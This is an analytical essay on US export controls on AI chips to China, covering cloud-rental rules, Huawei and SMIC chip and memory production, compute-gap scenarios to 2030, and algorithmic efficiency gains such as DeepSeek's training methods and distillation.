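**Chip factories.** A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Earlier rules required factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. This could help prevent another case like TSMC making dies for Huawei.

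These provisions do not stop a developer from bringing model weights home. The same document formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for weights, which the government never enforced.

The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau could still change the threshold.

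### How well the rule can work

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that the viability of cloud controls would depend on their scope, on technically robust enforcement, and on settling what counts as an export when the product is a service. The rule is clear about scope, at least for large clusters, but enforcement is more doubtful.

Data centres are easier to find than smuggled chips because they use so much power. Even 760 H100s draw about a megawatt, and a cluster fit for training a leading model draws many times that. Finding out who is using the chips is much harder. A Chinese developer can rent through an intermediary in a third country, and the operator may have little interest in asking who the real customer is. The rule obliges data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but the American government has no general system for checking what they report.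 ChinaTalk argues that the government should have cloud companies verify customers' identities, much as banks do, because without those records it cannot know how China is using compute or evading the rules.

The exemption for recommender systems creates another difficulty. ByteDance rents a very large number of chips and runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems, TikTok's. The chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so a company renting out chips would have to know what its customer is running as well as how much.

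The bureau's legal position is weakest for the chips that Chinese companies already rent. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. Closing that gap would probably require the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

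The bureau can threaten an operator's future supply of chips. A data-centre company that loses access to Nvidia's next generation has poor business prospects, so most large operators will probably comply even where the law is uncertain. Small operators with older chips and no plans to expand have less reason to comply. The market may already be reacting. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that suppliers and investors are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". The rule also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

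Slow enforcement would undo much of this. A training run takes only a few months, so investigators as slow as those in the Megaspeed inquiry would usually arrive long after the weights had left.

### Delay and leverage

Some people would rather let Chinese companies rent American chips than have them go without, because the owner of a rented chip can count the hours a customer uses, refuse to renew the contract or close the account the same day. A chip that is already in China stays usable whatever the US government decides, as does enriched uranium once a state has it.

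The delay formula supports part of this argument. Suppose China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, rents another million, and loses all the rented ones at once. Its compute falls by 36 per cent, to the level it would have had without renting. It then reaches new capabilities about three months later than if renting had continued, the same delay that a ban from the start would have caused. So a government that allows renting for a while gives up less than it seems to, as long as it cuts off the service when it matters. But it cannot take back the models that Chinese companies trained in the meantime, or what their engineers learned from training them.

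The leverage also depends on what the rented chips are used for. If Chinese banks and ministries relied on models running in Malaysia, a cut-off would hurt them within hours. But companies that train abroad and run their models at home would keep serving their customers, and only their next model would be late. Threatening that delay might be enough in a slow trade dispute, but it would be of little use in a military crisis lasting a few weeks.

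Supporters of renting also expect it to keep China dependent on American chips, since a company that can rent Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. Beijing resisted that dependence when it kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland. It has been more tolerant of Chinese companies using American chips abroad, perhaps because Chinese chips are hardest to substitute for them in training.

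The United States could monitor the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, but so far it mostly does not. Estimates of the amount rented range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so Washington's critics and supporters are both guessing, and non-American companies own much of the hardware. Rhodium Group models an alternative in which Chinese firms get remote access only through the large American cloud companies. Their use would be much easier to monitor and stop, but in the model the American lead in compute falls from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make.

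The November rule would allow such an arrangement, because officials will review licence applications case by case. They could approve some rentals on condition that the operator reports large training runs, or refuse nearly all of them. Their decisions on the data centres that must apply by 17 February will be the first real evidence of their approach.

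## Making chips at home, and cheaper hardware

A chip that a Chinese firm designs and makes at home needs no American licence, and no foreign data-centre owner can switch it off. Chinese-designed chips already supply about half of the computing power in China, although foreign factories made many of their parts. How much home production can shorten the delay depends on how many of these chips China can make, how good they are, and how much Nvidia's chips improve in the meantime.

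### From design to finished chip

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Its latest, the Ascend 950, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, half as many as the H100 that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI. Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking more chips together, as an enrichment plant can make up for weak centrifuges by using more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published figures showing how much of the combined speed a developer gets.

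Programmers use Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN software, which is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. Software is probably the easiest of Huawei's problems to fix, because every developer who has to work with Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can correct.

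Fabrication is harder. TSMC prints its finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. None has entered China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked a sale in 2019. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, relies on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water. These machines cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC uses several, which takes more machine time and raises costs.

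SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports, based on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, that SMIC is still increasing density but its chips remain much less efficient than foreign ones.

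SMIC also needs more DUV machines to expand. China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy one immersion model under Dutch controls, though a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop that. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have begun to make their own. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts their output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and adds that a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce any chips. China promoted its EUV work again in October, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was not persuaded that China was close.

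The most detailed forecast is Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). They expect Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. They base these dates on the history of ASML, which shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, though commercial production with them began only in 2019. The industry analyst Dylan Patel sounds more optimistic, predicting entirely Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030, but ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years. One company's history is weak evidence, and China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover.

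Even a good machine produces some faulty dies, and the share that work is called the yield. Defects occur roughly at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, a production line with a 70 per cent yield for small phone processors would have a yield of only 12 per cent for dies of the largest size. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the dies in Huawei's 910C and 35 per cent for the much smaller dies in its 950, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

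Low yield is costly, but it does not currently limit Huawei's output. At a 35 per cent yield, making 1.5 million chips with two dies each, or three million dies, would take about 60,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process that many on its advanced lines in one month of 2026. Those lines also make phone chips, but they can still produce far more AI dies than Huawei can use.

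### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Chinese AI chip production in 2026. Chinese firms have been using up foreign memory that they stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. In its estimate of Huawei's output for the year, Chinese makers supply little of this memory.

| Memory in the chip | Model | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
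| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 910C | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Chinese | 950DT | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches a figure Huawei reportedly gave for its own shipments, but the split is less certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Half of the chips use slower memory that suits only part of running a model.

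China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has the money to expand. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times what it was a year earlier, although a worldwide shortage had pushed up prices. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will increase its wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month three years later.

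*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts CXMT one product cycle behind, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Both identify memory as the bottleneck, and the volume of memory matters more for total output than its generation. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

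### Packaging

China is strongest in packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into one device. Its firms have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and American controls leave out much of the equipment it requires. Huawei therefore plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool.

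AI chips will be harder to stack. If 70 per cent of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two working dies. For the largest dies, the share is about 1 per cent, before counting bonding failures. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to sell a stacked chip, made on a much finer process, in 2028.

### How much compute Huawei adds

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent within the margin of error. In 2025, McGuire predicted that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, or two million on very generous assumptions. Huawei is doing better than his main prediction, but its share has hardly changed.

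Huawei's future output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese memory, it would reach about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's capacity to make this memory grows 18-fold in four years. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

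These percentages exaggerate the compute gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also imports, smuggles and rents chips. The growth of China's own stock is a better guide to the delay. China had about two million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025. If its factories added one million every year and nothing came from abroad, it would have five million after three years, or 2.5 times as many. If the stock doubled every year, it would be eight times as large after three years.

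With constant chip output, China is in much the same position as a state with an enrichment plant of fixed size. With methods still improving threefold a year, a capability three years away would arrive about 11 months late, and one six years away about 28 months late. The delay keeps growing until China can expand its factories, so controls on memory and chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than controls on chips.

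### The Horinger data centre

Production estimates rest on company plans and assumptions about supply, so it helps to check them against an actual site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They measured the cooling equipment on each building from satellite images, then worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for modern AI servers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the towers showed which of the other buildings were running.

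The next step was to estimate which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the campus's computing power. The campus seems to have plenty of electricity, but it lacks chips.

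If each side trained its best model at its largest site, a 14-fold gap would put the Chinese model about 18 months behind at the illustrative growth rates, or 46 months if methods depended entirely on compute. But a Chinese developer could link several sites or rent a bigger one abroad. Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or growth of about 45 per cent a year.

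### Cheaper hardware

Buyers can also get more compute because each new generation of chips does more for the same money. Prices are mostly private, but two Nvidia chips give a rough rate of improvement. An H100 sold for about $25,000. A B300, which came out about three years later, costs roughly $40,000 and does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so the price of one H100-equivalent has fallen to about $16,000. Compute per dollar therefore improved by 16 per cent a year, or by about 60 per cent a year if the buyer can use the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

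Neither rate is enough to double a country's compute every year, so spending has to grow too. The fall in price may also have paused. CNAS (2026) found that chip supply was lagging behind demand and that scarcity was pushing prices up.

A state denied AI chips gains from cheaper chips only if it can buy them or make something similar. Prices on China's black market have instead risen. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has half the arithmetic speed of an H100. At that price, the 950DT costs about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, more than Americans paid for the H100 itself. Huawei's chip compares better for running finished models, because the 950DT and the B300 give about the same memory speed per dollar.

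Chips have become cheaper to use partly because developers learned to train and run models with shorter numbers, and any chip designer, including Huawei, can do the same. Huawei's 910C had no built-in 8-bit arithmetic. Its 950 does, and it performs about a third more low-precision operations a second than the 910C with 40 per cent less silicon. But shortening the numbers works only a few times before they become too crude to be useful. Huawei can't yet get the savings from denser transistors, because making them takes machines that the controls withhold. While that lasts, cheaper hardware mostly helps the leader and widens the compute gap.

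### A fixed target and a moving one

The strongest reason to expect chip denial to hold up better, in one respect, than nuclear denial did is that leading chips keep improving, so a country that copies the chips of 2022 will still be behind. In Kemp's account, the technology needed for a first bomb stayed the same while ordinary engineering skills rose almost everywhere. A centrifuge built to a 1960 design still makes bomb material, and the materials and machine tools needed to build it have become easier to find.

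| | Basic centrifuge plant | Advanced chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $10 million for 5,000 centrifuges, plus the building and its systems | Well over $10 billion |
| Suppliers | Materials on open sale in most countries | A few toolmakers, one of which, ASML, has 5,100 suppliers of its own |
| Know-how | About 15 technical staff without relevant experience | Thousands of specialists, and years of testing with toolmakers |
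| Time to develop the key machine | About two years | 13 years from ASML's first EUV shipments to commercial production |
| Standard to reach | The same as in 1960 | Rises with every generation |

China is far more industrially capable than most of the countries Kemp studied, but its task exceeds theirs by a much wider margin. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a fault in any of several critical ones can make it useless for production.

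Huawei aims to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, its late-2028 chip will come close to the B200 that Nvidia released in late 2024, which would still leave it about four years behind. Nvidia is also improving its chips, and its best would go from about 7 times the performance of Huawei's best in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei has since brought forward part of this schedule, but they still think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Launching chips earlier also would not increase the supply of memory.

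Continued improvement in leading chips protects a lead, but it does not keep any particular capability out of reach. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, Horinger could do the training calculations for GPT-4 in about a week. China can reach a fixed capability like that with chips four years behind the best, once it has enough of them. The advantage would also shrink if leading chips stopped improving, because Huawei would then be trying to match a fixed level of performance.

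### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

A common objection to the controls is that they speed up the development of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its next chip. Patel, quoted by ICLE, a law and economics centre, thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long term unless AI proves decisive soon. Asia Society and The Cipher Brief both say the controls have already stimulated domestic investment in China.

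Sales figures fit this view. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 91 per cent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It also expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). But a worldwide AI boom and a memory shortage in the same years would have raised Chinese chipmakers' sales under any export policy.

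Beijing's drive to make its own chips is also older than the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the effort to years before the AI boom. Beijing's refusal of most of the licensed H200s suggests that it wants domestic substitutes even when it can buy American chips.

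The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has published both versions within a week. In its report on SMIC, unnamed observers call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. Five days later, Zhang wrote that tighter controls are accelerating the move. If the move is irreversible, relaxing the controls now would not slow Huawei down. Global Times also has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the controls are futile.

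Comparing products could help separate the two causes. If denial drives self-reliance, Chinese firms should be replacing what the United States withholds much faster than similar goods it lets them buy. The machines that bond stacked dies offer a small test, because China can import most of them freely. Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own version in March 2026. This suggests that Chinese firms work on replacements even for goods they can still import, although Naura's customers may expect the United States to restrict these machines next.

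A better test would be for the American and Chinese governments to allow chip sales for a year or two. If Chinese companies then ordered less from Huawei, that would show that denial had been supporting the company. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes the policy that would follow, which is to sell China better American chips to take customers from Huawei. That could not work quickly in 2026, because Huawei sells every chip it can make, and losing a few customers would only shorten its waiting list.

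The memory shortage also limits how much chip denial helps Huawei. Extra orders don't become extra chips until someone makes more memory, so for now denial probably helps Huawei mainly by giving it software experience and money to invest. According to ICLE, some sceptics of chip controls would for this reason keep or tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell chips to China gives it more incentive to make its own, which equipment controls make harder.

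### The compute gap to 2030

How much the United States could lose from faster Chinese self-reliance depends on how far Chinese chip production can rise, and Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios give a range. They compare American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Chinese firms rent through the large American cloud companies, while in the strict scenario the main routes to compute are all closed at once. Each scenario has one version in which China succeeds in expanding chip production and another in which it struggles.

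| Scenario | Compute gap in 2027 | In 2030, weak Chinese expansion | In 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

At the illustrative growth rates, a 17-fold gap puts Chinese models about 19 months behind, a 5-fold gap about 11 months, and a 3-fold gap about 7 months. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, with the United States wary of Chinese retaliation and China continuing to pursue self-reliance regardless. Both scenarios also assume that the United States closes the smuggling routes and the unregulated rental market, which it has not yet done.

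Under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 is about eight months shorter if Chinese expansion is strong than if it is weak. If expansion is weak, a transactional policy shortens the lead by about the same amount compared with strict enforcement. The objection about self-reliance therefore concerns a large effect. Suppose the objection is entirely right, so that strict controls cause strong Chinese expansion and a transactional policy would have left it weak. The lead in 2030 is then 5 months under either policy. On these figures, controls that backfired completely would have lost their benefit by 2030 but left the United States no worse off, and American developers would have had a larger lead until then than under the transactional policy.

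The balance could be worse after 2030, when Huawei hopes to have stacked AI chips and China may be closer to making its own lithography machines. Denial could gain a year in the 2020s and lose it in the 2030s if it led China to build a chip industry that would not otherwise exist. But Beijing was already funding that industry before 2022, so denial can account for only part of it.

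## Getting the same capability from less compute

China can add compute by buying, smuggling, renting or making chips. Developers can also manage with less compute, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Export controls on chips do not affect these efficiency gains, and nuclear weapons programmes have never had anything comparable.

A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, because in too small a piece so many neutrons escape that the chain reaction dies out. Experienced weapon designers need less material than beginners, which is why critics have long called the International Atomic Energy Agency's significant quantities too high. But better design reduces the amount needed by a factor of a few at most, and designers cannot repeat that reduction every year. Better centrifuges enrich uranium faster, but they don't change the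 minimum amount a bomb needs, and each kilogram of bomb-grade material still takes about the same separative work.

The compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen much further. Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The same reduction applied to 25 kg of uranium-235 would leave about one gram.

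### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to explain how an AI company could measure its gains in algorithmic efficiency. The company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From its records of how performance rose with compute under the 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The 2026 methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient.

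Outsiders don't have these records. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two substitutes. One is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute each new model needs to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model to the compute, release date and performance of many AI models. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so both methods have few data points. The first can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 240 million.

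Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, for years the standard one, covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Epoch found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, close to the illustrative rate of 3 in the delay formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also relies on research from 2024, gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

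Newer estimates are mostly higher. Old and new models are hard to compare on any one test, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that a model scores about 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The paper's main estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year, with results for different families of models ranging from twofold to fiftyfold. Two other approaches in the paper give about tenfold and twentyfold.

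Epoch AI's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes gains from post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to reason and follow instructions. A researcher who worked on both this estimate and the 2024 one concedes that the earlier study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Correcting this could make the estimated rate much lower.

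Running a model of a given capability also takes less compute over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tracks the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. With the effect of better hardware removed, efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year. A country short of chips can therefore serve more users each year with the chips it has, as well as train better models.

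### Gains that depend on scale

A developer with few chips may not benefit fully from these rates. In small models, the methods Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and other published methods accounted for less than another tenfold. Together, they explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

They attribute most of the rest to the transformer and to Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save more compute as training runs grow. Together they account for 88 per cent of the gain that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply about a 2.2-fold improvement a year for runs of 10²³ operations, but notes that this figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

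If many gains depend on scale, a state whose compute has stopped growing will fall behind even if it knows every new method. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods stop helping a developer once it lacks the training compute to use them. In Davidson's milder example, the 2026 methods are 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones on the smaller 2025 compute budget, instead of 3.3 times. Davidson suspects that the real difference is small from one model to the next, because companies measure their progress every few months, but it could add up over several years of denial.

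Better data, by contrast, seems to help small developers a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, a very small run, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes 3.7 times. Together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think better model designs have mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible.

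### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, records the company's progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It reports each model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code.

The research organisation METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and by about 17 per cent a year in the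 second.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's models are improving faster, but it does not directly measure efficiency, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute within a few months. If so, the rate of improvement should fall again once the backlog is gone. The sample of code was also small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the scores.

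Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open models' capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best open models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December, names the same limitation.

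Whether the acceleration came from better methods or more chips, the Chinese developer under denial is further behind in effective compute until it gets them too. If OpenAI has found better methods and kept them to itself, its algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than its rivals'. If it has mainly used more chips, the compute gap between its largest runs and its rivals' has widened.

### A training run that needs 10,000 chips

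Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for three months today. The table shows how many of the same chips a developer would later need to train an equally capable model in the same length of time, at four of the rates above.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, as calculated by Epoch AI | 4,500 | 2,000 |
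| 2.7-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3,700 | 1,400 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1,700 | 280 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,000 | 100 |

A developer with only 1,000 chips could do the run after 28 months at the 2.7-fold rate, or after one year at the tenfold rate, without acquiring new chips. Newer chips would shorten the wait.

Any fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. With OpenAI's 2022 methods, the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent under the American rule of November 2026 would take more than two years to train GPT-4. After four years of improvement at 2.7-fold a year, they would take about two weeks.

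Officials could lower the limit every year to keep pace, but at the 2.7-fold rate, the 10,000-chip run would need only about 26 chips after six years, which would fit in four servers. No licensing system could track every customer that small. The real number would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes that the methods work as well on 26 chips as on 10,000, and the evidence on scale makes that doubtful.

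### Followers reach old capabilities, leaders reach new ones

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers. Followers reach an existing capability once its cost falls far enough, but by then the biggest spender has used the same efficiency improvements to reach a more advanced one.

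Clear evidence supports the first half of the argument. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because methods improved and hardware became cheaper. The second half depends on whether more compute can still improve performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from more compute, and followers catch up.

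Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument is discouraging for a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a nerve agent, because falling costs eventually bring that ability within reach of the target state, and later of much smaller groups. Governments gain the time between the first model with the capability and the first one in dangerous hands. Pilz, Heim and Brown want leading developers to use that time to warn governments and build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They expect this to work less well in biology, where attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

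The argument is more encouraging for a government that wants to keep a relative lead. If both sides' methods improve threefold, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. Leaders can widen that ratio by keeping their best methods private, and they gain more from methods that work best at large scale. They can also lose the lead by publishing a model's weights.

### DeepSeek's methods and the $5.6 million run

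DeepSeek's papers are the most detailed public account of how a Chinese developer has worked with restricted chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes a model trained on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China with slower links between them.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

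Other methods dealt directly with the slow link. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between machines. These measures recovered much of the performance that would have been lost to the weaker link, but they could not have replaced missing chips.

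DeepSeek needed 2.8 million chip-hours for the whole run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability released five months earlier, took 30.8 million hours on H100s. The elevenfold difference is too large to come from five months of general progress alone, even at tenfold a year. Much of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a simpler design that uses every weight for every token. The comparison shows how much developers differ at a given date, so it's a poor measure of how fast the field improves.

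News reports emphasized the model's training cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The paper says this covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. Buying 2,048 chips at about $25,000 each would have cost about $50 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

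The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 for its next well-known model, R1, also needs careful reading, because it covers only teaching the finished V3 model to reason, on 512 H800s. Neither figure shows what a new competitor would have to spend. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can make up for a moderate disadvantage in chips, and that a shortage gives them a reason to try. It doesn't prove that chip controls fail, as is sometimes claimed, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers with many more chips could adopt them too. As Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict, the methods brought a fixed capability within reach of more developers but did little to remove the leaders' advantage in compute.

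### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation. It sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The answers can include worked solutions to hard problems, which are scarce on the internet and expensive to get from human experts.

Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation alone does not take a student much beyond its teacher, so a country that relies on it can follow closely but has to wait for the leader to release each new model.

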